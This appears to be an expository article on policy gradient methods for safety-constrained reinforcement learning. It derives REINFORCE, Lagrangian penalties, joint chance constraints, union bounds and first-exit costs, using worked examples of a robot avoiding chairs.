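# Policy gradient methods for constrained reinforcement learning with safety constraints

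## Reinforcement learning, policy gradients and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that express the agent's behaviour as a formula with adjustable parameters, run the agent, and shift the parameters a little in the direction that raises the expected reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must meet even when breaking them would earn more reward. Many of these requirements concern safety. For example, a mobile robot must avoid people and furniture, and a power grid controller must keep the voltage stable.

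### States, actions and returns

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability distribution $\mu$ for the first state, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the finite-horizon version, the process starts at time 0 and stops at a fixed time $T$, the horizon. One run from 0 to $T$ is an episode. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) uses this version for safety problems.

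For example, a robot has to cross a room with chairs in it to reach a door. The state is the square of floor the robot stands on, an action is a move to a neighbouring square or a wait, and $T$ is 20. The floor is slippery, so a move sometimes carries the robot one square to the side, and nobody has measured how often. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each time step it spends at the door, so arriving earlier earns more. It can take a short route between the chairs or a long one along the wall.

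A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. It gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, for instance the weights of a neural network. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and the ordinary aim of reinforcement learning is to find the parameters with the highest expected return:

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(S_t, A_t)\right].$$

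The expectation averages over the starting square, over the random choices of the policy and over the slips of the robot.

### The gradient of the expected return

Gradient ascent on $V$ requires the derivative of $V$ with respect to $\theta$. Changing $\theta$ changes the robot's moves and therefore the squares it visits, but the probabilities linking moves to squares are unknown. A short calculation gives the derivative without them. *Part 3*, a chapter of OpenAI's online course Spinning Up, sets it out step by step.

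Write $\tau$ for a whole episode, that is, the list of its states and actions, and $R(\tau)$ for its return. The probability of the episode is a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Since the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, the chain rule gives the log-derivative identity: the gradient of an episode's probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The identity turns the gradient of an expectation back into an expectation:

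$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm of the product is a sum of logarithms. Neither $\mu$ nor $P$ contains $\theta$, so their terms have zero gradient and the unknown dynamics drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\right].$$

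The quantity $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$ is the score of the action. Moving $\theta$ a small step along the score makes that action more likely in that state. The programmer knows the policy and can record the states, actions and rewards, so averaging the expression inside the last expectation over a batch of episodes gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The calculation does not differentiate the reward, so the reward can be discontinuous, such as one that jumps from 0 to 1.

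We can check the policy gradient formula by hand at the fork on the robot's starting square. Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the average return is 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one. The score is then $1-p$ for the short route and $-p$ for the long one. At $p = 0.8$ the formula gives $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times 6 = 0.64$. Differentiating the expected return $V = 6 + 4p$ directly with respect to $\theta$ gives $4p(1-p)$, which is also 0.64.

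The estimator goes back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which named the family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for the factors in its update rule. Williams proved that the average update points along the gradient of the expected reward, first for single decisions and then for episodes with one reward at the end. The proof did not establish where the updates lead in the long run, and Williams reported that the episodic version was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past time steps.

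### Crediting an action with later rewards only

Part of that slowness has an easy cure. The formula above multiplies the score of the robot's tenth move by the whole return, including rewards from the first nine steps, which the tenth move cannot have influenced. Those early rewards contribute nothing to the expected gradient. To see why, note that in any state the probabilities of the actions sum to 1, whatever $\theta$ is. The expected score is therefore zero:

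$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

At the fork, $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0$. Now consider a reward from time $k$ and an action at a later time $t$. When the agent draws the action, the reward is already a settled number. It multiplies a score whose average is zero, and the product averages zero too. Striking out all such products leaves

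$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\sum_{k=t}^{T} r(S_k,A_k)\right].$$

The inner sum is the reward-to-go. The removed products had zero mean but nonzero variance, so they only added noise, as OpenAI points out. Without them, the same accuracy takes fewer episodes. Because the expected score is zero, one can also subtract a baseline, such as the average return from the current state, from the weight on the score to reduce the noise further.

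Textbooks often justify dropping past rewards by saying that an action cannot affect the past. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, gives a second proof that does not require dropping any terms. Because the return is a sum, its expectation splits into one expectation per reward, and the reward at time $k$ depends only on the part of the episode up to $k$. Applying the log-derivative identity to that part produces only the scores up to time $k$. Collecting the terms by score then gives the reward-to-go. Both proofs lead to the same estimator, but Siboni's shows more plainly how much the result depends on the return being a sum of per-step terms.

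Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put the result in the form now known as the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta) = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how much the agent visits state $s$ under the policy, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward-to-go after action $a$ in state $s$. (With a finite horizon, the time step is part of the state.) The derivative of $d^{\pi}$ does not appear, even though changing the policy changes which states the agent visits. Sutton and colleagues also proved that a learned estimate can replace $Q^{\pi}$. If the estimate and the policy satisfy a compatibility condition, the gradient stays exact and the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Policy gradients remain in wide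 use, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the training methods of large language models from the same identity.

### Constraints and the Lagrangian

So far the robot has no reason to avoid the chairs. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, a cost $c(s,a)$, and a limit $d$ on its expected sum:

$$\max_\theta V(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c(S_t,A_t)\right] \le d.$$

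Recent work, such as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still uses the model from Eitan Altman's 1999 account, often with a discount that gives later costs less weight. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this model as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released simulated control tasks to go with it. For the robot, let the cost be 1 for each time step in which it touches a chair. Suppose that it averages 0.3 such steps per episode on the short route and 0.02 on the long route, and that the limit is 0.1.

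The standard way to solve the problem is to move the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = V(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and the weight $\lambda$ is the multiplier. Imagine that for each policy an opponent picks the multiplier that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push $L$ down without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than make the second term zero, and $L$ equals $V$. Maximising over $\theta$ against this opponent is thus the same as solving the constrained problem.

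The Lagrangian owes its popularity to a rearrangement. Return and cost are both expected sums over the same time steps, so for a given $\lambda$ they merge:

$$V(\theta) - \lambda\,C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(r(S_t,A_t) - \lambda\,c(S_t,A_t)\big)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the expected return of an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r - \lambda c$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses this cost-augmented reward, as do many practical algorithms, because any method for unconstrained problems then applies. The policy gradient formula still holds with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$.

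### Why a fixed penalty needs tuning

The simplest method is to choose a fixed $\lambda$ by hand and train on $r - \lambda c$. In the robot's room, the short route is worth $10 - 0.3\lambda$ and the long route $6 - 0.02\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 4/0.28$, about 14.3. Below that value, the best policy always takes the short route, at three times the permitted cost. Above it, the best policy always takes the long route, which leaves most of the permitted cost unused and earns less return than the constraint allows. The constrained optimum takes the short route in two episodes out of seven, for an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected return of about 7.1. No fixed $\lambda$ makes this policy the unique optimum, because even at $\lambda = 4/0.28$ it ties with every other mixture of the two routes.

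The figure of 14.3 also depends on how often the robot slips into a chair, which the designer does not know. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out more generally in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that good coefficients depend on the transition probabilities. The designer therefore has to find a coefficient by trial and error, and the range that works can be narrow. In the experiments of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) on Ant-Circle, a simulated locomotion task, a penalty of 1 produced policies that earned high reward but incurred massive constraint costs, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward. In the experiments of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), some coefficients that gave satisfactory behaviour in one domain could fail catastrophically in another.

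Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trace these troubles to the meaning of the penalty coefficient. A limit specifies the outcome the designer requires, in the units of the cost, whereas a penalty coefficient sets an exchange rate between cost and reward and determines the resulting cost only indirectly. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero after training. A systematic search for the right penalty took seven training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of 20 penalty values hit the target, whereas a method that adjusts the multiplier during training hit it with 15 of the same 20 values as its step size. Both examples are supervised learning tasks, without the long episodes and noisy returns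 of reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence of what the coefficient means than of how easily a robot would learn. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is suitable when the designer has a preference but no definite limit in mind.

The multiplier can be adjusted automatically by raising it while the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it while there is slack, which removes the need to search for it by hand. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, this approach converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data, because constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap, meaning that choosing the multiplier first and the policy second leads to the same optimal value as the reverse order. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues agree that there is no gap but reject the conclusion that the approach finds the optimal policy.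 In their counterexample, a monitoring robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two locations and otherwise as much time as possible at a third. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that the robot learns to do so. The example of the room with the chairs supports them. At $\lambda = 14.3$ the Lagrangian equals 7.1, the true constrained optimum, for every mixture of routes, including those that break the limit, so even a multiplier that gives the optimal value can leave the policy undetermined.

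### From a sum of costs to a whole episode

A limit on an expected sum of costs does not determine how the cost is distributed across episodes. Suppose that the robot may spend an average of one time step per episode in contact with a chair. A policy that touches a chair for one step in every episode meets this limit, and so does a policy that crosses without contact nine times out of ten and spends ten steps tangled in the chairs the tenth time. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the expected sum treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. Chen and colleagues object that a cumulative limit can accept a violation in every episode, which is intolerable where one collision with a pedestrian is too many.

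For such cases the natural requirement is a high probability of staying safe throughout the episode. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) likewise recommends limiting a probability when there is a clear failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle. This requirement is harder to handle mathematically. Splitting the return by time step and folding the cost into the reward both worked because the quantities were sums. An episode is safe only if every step from 0 to $T$ is safe, so its safety is a product of values that are 1 for a safe step and 0 for an unsafe one, and a single unsafe step makes the product zero. How do the policy gradient and the multiplier change when the constraint concerns the whole episode instead of a sum over its steps?

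## The probability of staying safe for a whole episode

### The joint chance constraint

A requirement of safety over a whole episode starts from a safe set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$, the set of states in which the agent has to stay. For the robot, it consists of the squares where it touches no chair. The safety probability of a policy is the probability that all $T+1$ states of an episode lie in this set. The joint chance constraint puts a lower limit on it:

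$$\mathbb{P}\big(S_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of episodes in which the agent is allowed to leave the safe set. In optimisation, a chance constraint is a condition that must hold with at least a given probability. This one is "joint" because a single probability covers all time steps together.

The same probability can cover several conditions at once. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, controlled a tank that has random inflows and feeds a distillation column. They required at least a given probability that the tank level and the concentrations of two substances would all stay within their limits at every time step. A single violation made the episode a failure, and further violations did not make it worse.

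The safety indicator $G$ expresses the same requirement as a product. Write $\mathbb{1}(S_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}})$ for the quantity that is 1 if the state at time $t$ is safe and 0 if it is not. Then

$$G = \prod_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{1}(S_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}})$$

is 1 for a fully safe episode and 0 for any other. The expectation of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}[G] \ge 1-\delta$, the form that Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, use.

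The probability averages over everything random in an episode, including the starting state. If the robot starts in a cramped corner in 1% of episodes and always hits a chair from there, but never hits one from anywhere else, its safety probability is 0.99. A designer who wants the limit to hold from every starting state has to specify that explicitly. Geibel and Wysotzki, for instance, applied their limit separately to each state in a chosen set of starting states.

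### How it differs from similar constraints

Consider three policies for a task with 100 time steps per episode.

| Policy | Expected unsafe steps per episode | Probability of being safe at a given step | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one unsafe step in every episode, at a random time | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| A 1% risk at every step, independent of the other steps | 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
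| Unsafe throughout in 1% of episodes, safe in the rest | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cumulative constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps, so it accepts all three policies or none of them. A separate chance constraint at each step, which requires $\mathbb{P}(S_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}) \ge 1-\delta$ for every $t$, also accepts all or none. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) points out that the joint constraint is stricter than the separate ones. With $\delta = 0.05$, the joint constraint rejects the first two policies in the table and accepts the last.

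Small risks per step add up over a long episode. If every step carries a 0.1% risk of leaving the safe set, whatever happened before, the agent stays safe for 200 steps with probability $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. To reach 99% over 200 steps, the risk per step has to fall to about 0.005%. Many controllers use a stagewise constraint, which requires the next state to be safe with a certain probability given the present state. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) contrasts this with a joint constraint. A stagewise limit of 99.9% permits a failure in almost one in five 200-step episodes.

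Setting $\delta = 0$ requires the policy to be safe with certainty. The distinctions then disappear, because the expected number of unsafe steps is zero exactly when the probability of an unsafe episode is zero. However, such a policy may not exist or may be useless. On the slippery floor, either route can end in contact with a chair, so the robot can be certain of avoiding the chairs only if it waits on its starting square, where it earns nothing. Chen and colleagues regard safety in every possible episode as the ideal, but settle for a high probability of safety because the ideal is so ambitious.

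### The union bound

A limit on unsafe steps can still guarantee the joint constraint if it is tight enough. Write $N$ for the number of unsafe states in an episode. By Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence

$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{P}(S_t \notin \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}) = \mathbb{E}[N].$$

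If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, $\mathbb{E}[N]$, is at most $\delta$, then the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. Paternain and colleagues built a learning method on this fact. They require the expected fraction of safe steps to be at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, which is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$ because an episode has $T+1$ states.

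The advantage is that $N$ is a sum over time steps, so $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$ is an ordinary cumulative constraint. Its Lagrangian adds a bonus of $\lambda$ to the reward for each safe step.

The tighter limit may be impossible to meet. Paternain and colleagues prove that a solution exists if some available policy has a safety probability of at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 200 states, such a policy fails in at most one in 4,000 episodes, although the designer asked for at most one in 20. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a policy that fails in 5% of episodes also meets the tighter limit if each failure lasts a single step.

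The duration of failures determines how conservative the bound is. The expected number of unsafe steps is the probability of a failure times the average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \mathbb{P}(N \ge 1)\;\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

Suppose a policy fails in 5% of episodes and stays unsafe for 20 steps each time. It exactly meets the joint constraint for $\delta = 0.05$. Its expected number of unsafe steps is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, so the union bound only shows that the failure probability is at most 1, which is true of any policy. The policy therefore violates the condition $\mathbb{E}[N] \le 0.05$ by a factor of 20. To satisfy it with failures of the same length, the policy could fail in at most 0.25% of episodes.

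If failures are brief, by contrast, the bound is only slightly conservative. With an independent risk of 0.1% at each of 200 steps, the risks sum to 0.2 and the true failure probability is 0.18. The conservatism therefore comes mainly from counting the same failure many times, and less from adding up many small risks. A common remedy, mentioned by Cordiano and colleagues, is to replace the joint constraint with one constraint per step and repeatedly adjust each step's share of $\delta$. This can help when some steps are riskier than others, but the per-step risks must still sum to at most $\delta$, and for the policy with 20-step failures they sum to 1 under any allocation.

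A bound in the other direction follows from the length of the episode. A failed episode contains at most $T+1$ unsafe states, so $\mathbb{E}[N] \le (T+1)\,\mathbb{P}(N\ge 1)$. Together the two bounds give

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{T+1} \le \mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

In the table above, $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is 1 and there are 100 steps, so the failure probability can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. Two of the policies attain these bounds. The policy that is unsafe at every step in 1% of episodes has a failure probability of 0.01, and the policy with one unsafe step in every episode has a failure probability of 1.

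### How much return the union bound costs

A constraint that is stricter than necessary excludes policies that the designer would have accepted, and the best of them may earn more. Chen and colleagues bound this loss in their Theorem 1. Let $P^\star$ be the highest expected return under the joint constraint and $\hat{P}^\star$ the highest under the tighter condition $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. Then

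$$\hat{P}^\star \le P^\star \le \hat{P}^\star + \hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\hat\lambda^\star$ is the optimal multiplier of the tighter problem, with the constraint written in terms of the fraction of safe steps.

The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the tighter condition also meets the joint constraint. For the right inequality, Chen and colleagues introduce a third problem with the looser condition $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta(T+1)$. Every policy that meets the joint constraint also meets this one, so $P^\star$ is at most the looser problem's best return. The required fraction of safe steps is $1-\delta/(T+1)$ in the tighter problem and $1-\delta$ in the looser one, a difference of $\delta T/(T+1)$. The multiplier is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. This rate never increases as the limit loosens further, so the total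 rise is at most the multiplier times the difference.

The room with the chairs illustrates the theorem. Suppose 10% of episodes on the short route have three contact steps each, which gives the average of 0.3, and 2% of episodes on the long route have one contact step each, which gives the average of 0.02. Let $\delta$ be 0.05. Under the joint constraint, the robot may take the short route in three episodes out of eight, because $\tfrac{3}{8}\times 0.1 + \tfrac{5}{8}\times 0.02 = 0.05$. Its expected return is then 7.5. Under the union bound, it has to keep the expected number of contact steps at or below 0.05, so it can take the short route in only three episodes out of 28, and its expected return is about 6.4.

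The actual loss is about 1.1, but the theorem only limits it to about 14.3, and no policy in this room has an expected return above 10. The limit is the multiplier, $4/0.28$ units of return per contact step, times the one extra contact step that the looser problem permits (1.05 instead of 0.05).

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on the loss can be conservative. For long episodes it is close to $\hat\lambda^\star\delta$, which may not vanish as $\delta$ approaches 0 because the multiplier $\hat\lambda^\star$ depends on $\delta$ and can grow as the requirement becomes stricter. In their simulated navigation task with five obstacles, the bound shrank as the safety level rose, but it showed no such trend in a variant with a less flexible policy. They attribute the difference to the policy, but the variant also had episodes five times as long and only one obstacle, so the comparison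 does not isolate the cause.

The theorem assumes that for every possible policy, some setting of $\theta$ reproduces its action probabilities exactly. The proof needs this assumption for the right inequality, which requires the cumulative problem to have no duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that there is no gap when the choice is among all policies. A neural network of fixed size does not satisfy the assumption in a continuous state space. Chen and colleagues state that if the policy class comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of every policy, the result still holds with an extra error term, which shrinks as the class grows. In the discounted setting, with a factor $\gamma < 1$ per time step, Paternain and colleagues show that such an approximation changes the dual optimum by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which equals $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma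 = 0.99$. The left inequality does not need the assumption, so the safety guarantee of the union bound holds for any policy class.

### The safety flag and the first-exit cost

The union bound loses accuracy because it counts every unsafe step. Charging only for the first one removes the loss entirely. To do this, the designer adds a bit to the state, the safety flag $\xi_t$, which is 1 as long as every state so far has been safe. It drops to 0 when the agent first leaves the safe set and stays there even if the agent returns:

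$$\xi_t = \xi_{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(S_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}).$$

The cost at time $t$ is $c_t = \xi_{t-1} - \xi_t$. It equals 1 at the first unsafe state and 0 at all other times. For an episode that starts in a safe state, $\xi_0$ is 1 and the costs telescope:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = \xi_0 - \xi_T = 1 - G.$$

Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\right] = 1 - \mathbb{P}\big(S_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t\big).$$

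The violation probability is now an expected sum of costs, and the joint chance constraint is a cumulative constraint with the limit $\delta$. The policy that fails for 20 steps in 5% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.05, which equals its violation probability.

The flag is necessary because the cost of an unsafe state depends on the past. When the robot touches a chair, the cost is 1 at the first contact and 0 at any later one, and the robot's current square does not show whether it has already touched one. With the flag in the state, the cost depends only on the current state and the transition to the next, so the model is again a Markov decision process. The flag doubles the number of states, but the Lagrangian still combines reward and cost into the single reward $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is now the penalty for a failed episode. In the robot's room, the two routes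 tie at $\lambda = 50$, where $10 - 0.1 \times 50$ and $6 - 0.02 \times 50$ are both 5. A policy can ignore the flag when it selects actions, but the best policies generally use it. A later section discusses the consequences.

Schmid and colleagues put the whole constraint on the final state instead. If the agent can never leave an unsafe state, the episode was safe exactly when its last state is safe. If it can leave, they add a binary variable that records whether it has entered an unsafe state. In both cases $G$ depends only on the end of the augmented episode.

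The idea of a one-time cost goes back at least to Geibel and Wysotzki, who used a definition of risk that Geibel had proposed in 2001. They call the dangerous states error states and define the risk of a state $x$ under a policy $\pi$ as the probability of ever entering one:

$$\rho^\pi(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(X_i \text{ is an error state for some } i \mid X_0 = x\big).$$

Their motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake. In their model, an error state ends the episode. The agent then moves to an extra state in which nothing further happens, and the move costs 1. Every episode has a total cost of 0 or 1, so the expected total cost equals the risk. No flag is necessary because a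 failure can happen only once.

However, ending the episode changes the problem. The agent loses all the reward it could have earned after a failure, which acts as an additional penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki observe this in a grid world where the agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal. Entering an error state carries no explicit punishment, but the agent can then no longer earn the reward. Ending the episode is realistic for an explosion. If the robot brushes against a chair and can still reach the door, the flag is a more faithful model, because it records the failure without changing what the robot can do or earn afterwards.

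### When there is no final time

Some agents, such as a power grid controller, run for an indefinite time. The joint constraint then has to cover all future steps:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(S_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If an episode has no time limit, a policy with a constant, nonzero risk per step cannot stay safe throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any $\delta$ below 1. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the probability of having stayed safe is 82% after 200 steps and under 1% after 5,000, and it continues to fall towards zero.

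Cordiano and colleagues extend the flag to this case. A constraint on the final value of the flag is no longer possible because there is no final step, but the first-exit cost still works. An agent can leave the safe set for the first time only once, so the first-exit probabilities at different times add up without double counting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{P}(\text{first exit at time } t) = \mathbb{P}(\text{the agent ever leaves the safe set}) \le \delta.$$

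This reformulation is exact and needs no union bound. The objective in such problems usually has a discount $\gamma$, but the constraint must not have one. Cordiano and colleagues therefore also store the current discount factor $\gamma^t$ in the state, so that a policy can depend on how heavily future performance still counts.

The sum also shows when the constraint is feasible: first exits must become rare fast enough for the infinite sum to stay below $\delta$. Cordiano and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose controller steers the state towards the origin, so that the expected squared distance shrinks at least as fast as $c\rho^t\lVert x_0\rVert^2$ for some $\rho < 1$. If every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least $a$ from the origin, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of being unsafe at time $t$ by $c\rho^t\lVert x_0\rVert^2/a$. Summing over all times gives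 a sufficient condition:

$$\frac{c\,\lVert x_0\rVert^2}{a(1-\rho)} \le \delta.$$

With $c = a = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition certifies starting points within about 0.07 of the origin, although the safe set extends to a distance of at least 1. The condition is conservative because its derivation counts all unsafe steps to bound first exits. But it proves that the constraint can be feasible even if individual disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

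Results from formal verification, which proves properties of systems mathematically, describe what a safe set must contain for the agent to have any chance of staying in it forever. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider systems with continuous dynamics and independent random disturbances from a bounded set. They prove that a system can stay in a closed and bounded safe set forever with positive probability, from at least one starting state, if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a region that no disturbance can push the system out of. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) reports a similar theorem, that the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing set, a region that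 the process never leaves once entered. For processes with a controller that selects actions, *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) likewise finds that the safe set must contain an "attractor".

A high probability of permanent safety thus depends on a place where safety is certain, at least when the dynamics and the disturbances do not change over time. In the robot's room, that place is the door. The robot can slip only when it moves, so once it reaches the door, it can wait there forever without risk. A patrol robot that has to keep moving between the chairs has no such place, and its probability of permanent safety is zero if the risk of contact in every round is at least some fixed positive amount. In the example of Cordiano and colleagues, the origin is an absorbing set when the disturbances multiply the state, because they have no effect there.

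A refuge also makes the probability easier to compute. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes*, note that the error of the standard approximations grows in proportion to the horizon, so extending a finite-horizon calculation does not work. They use absorbing sets to reduce the infinite-horizon problem to a finite one. Wu and colleagues do something similar when the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. They first compute a robust invariant set, then use sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching it safely within a fixed number of steps.

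Cordiano and colleagues adjust the multiplier automatically and solve for the best policy at each value to find the best policy under the infinite constraint. They prove that the reformulated problem has no duality gap if some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit. If no policy can meet the constraint from the starting state, the multiplier grows without bound. They also argue that the procedure converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit. That argument requires the risk of the successive policies to converge, which need not happen at a fork like the robot's. The best policy switches from one route to the other near a multiplier of 50, as it does near 14.3 under the cumulative limit, so the risk can keep alternating between 0.1 and 0.02. With $\delta = 0.05$, neither route alone is both within the limit and optimal.

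Discounting the cost avoids the infinite sum but changes the requirement. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a first exit at step 20 is weighted by $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so a 5% risk of exiting at that step appears as 1.8%. Geibel and Wysotzki noted that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk. They suggested using the discounted risk for learning, where it prevents oscillations, but still checking the undiscounted risk against the limit. Paternain and colleagues interpret discounting as ending the episode at a random time. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the episode lasts about 20 steps on average, and the discounted risk is the probability of failing before it ends.

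With discounting, Paternain and colleagues can use the union bound to guarantee safety only up to a chosen time $T_0$, provided the discounted expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\gamma^{T_0}\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $T_0 = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this limit is about 0.0003, and meeting it guarantees at least a 95% probability of staying safe through step 100. But a policy that leaves the safe set for one step in every episode, at step 159, also meets the limit, and its probability of staying safe forever is zero.

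## The gradient of the safety probability

An algorithm that enforces the joint chance constraint by making small changes to the policy needs the gradient of the safety probability $\mathbb{E}[G]$ with respect to $\theta$. This gradient can seem hard to compute because $G$ is a product of indicators, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Moving a state slightly leaves its indicator unchanged, except at the boundary of the safe set, where the indicator jumps between 0 and 1.

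### Why differentiating through the states fails

Suppose a robot stands 3 metres from a wall. It drives forward a distance $X$, which its policy draws from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1 metre. Currently, $\theta$ is 2 metres. The robot is safe if $X < 3$, which has probability 0.841. Raising $\theta$ lowers this probability at a rate of 0.242 per metre, which is the density of $X$ at the wall.

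The pathwise method estimates the rate by writing $X = \theta + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $\theta$, and differentiating the outcome of each simulated drive with respect to $\theta$. It fails here because the outcome changes only when a drive switches from safe to unsafe. If $\theta$ rises by one centimetre and the noise stays the same, about 0.24% of the drives switch, and if it rises by one millimetre, about 0.024% switch. An infinitely small rise switches no drive unless it ended exactly at the wall, so every simulated drive has a derivative of 0. The average is therefore also 0, however many drives the programmer simulates.

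*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, distinguishes derivatives of paths from derivatives of the probability measure. The pathwise method differentiates the cost function, which must therefore be differentiable. The score method, which underlies REINFORCE, differentiates the probabilities of the outcomes and needs only the values of the cost function, so that function may be discontinuous. One of the survey's standard problems is estimating the gradient of an expected indicator, in this case the probability that a new design beats the best one so far.

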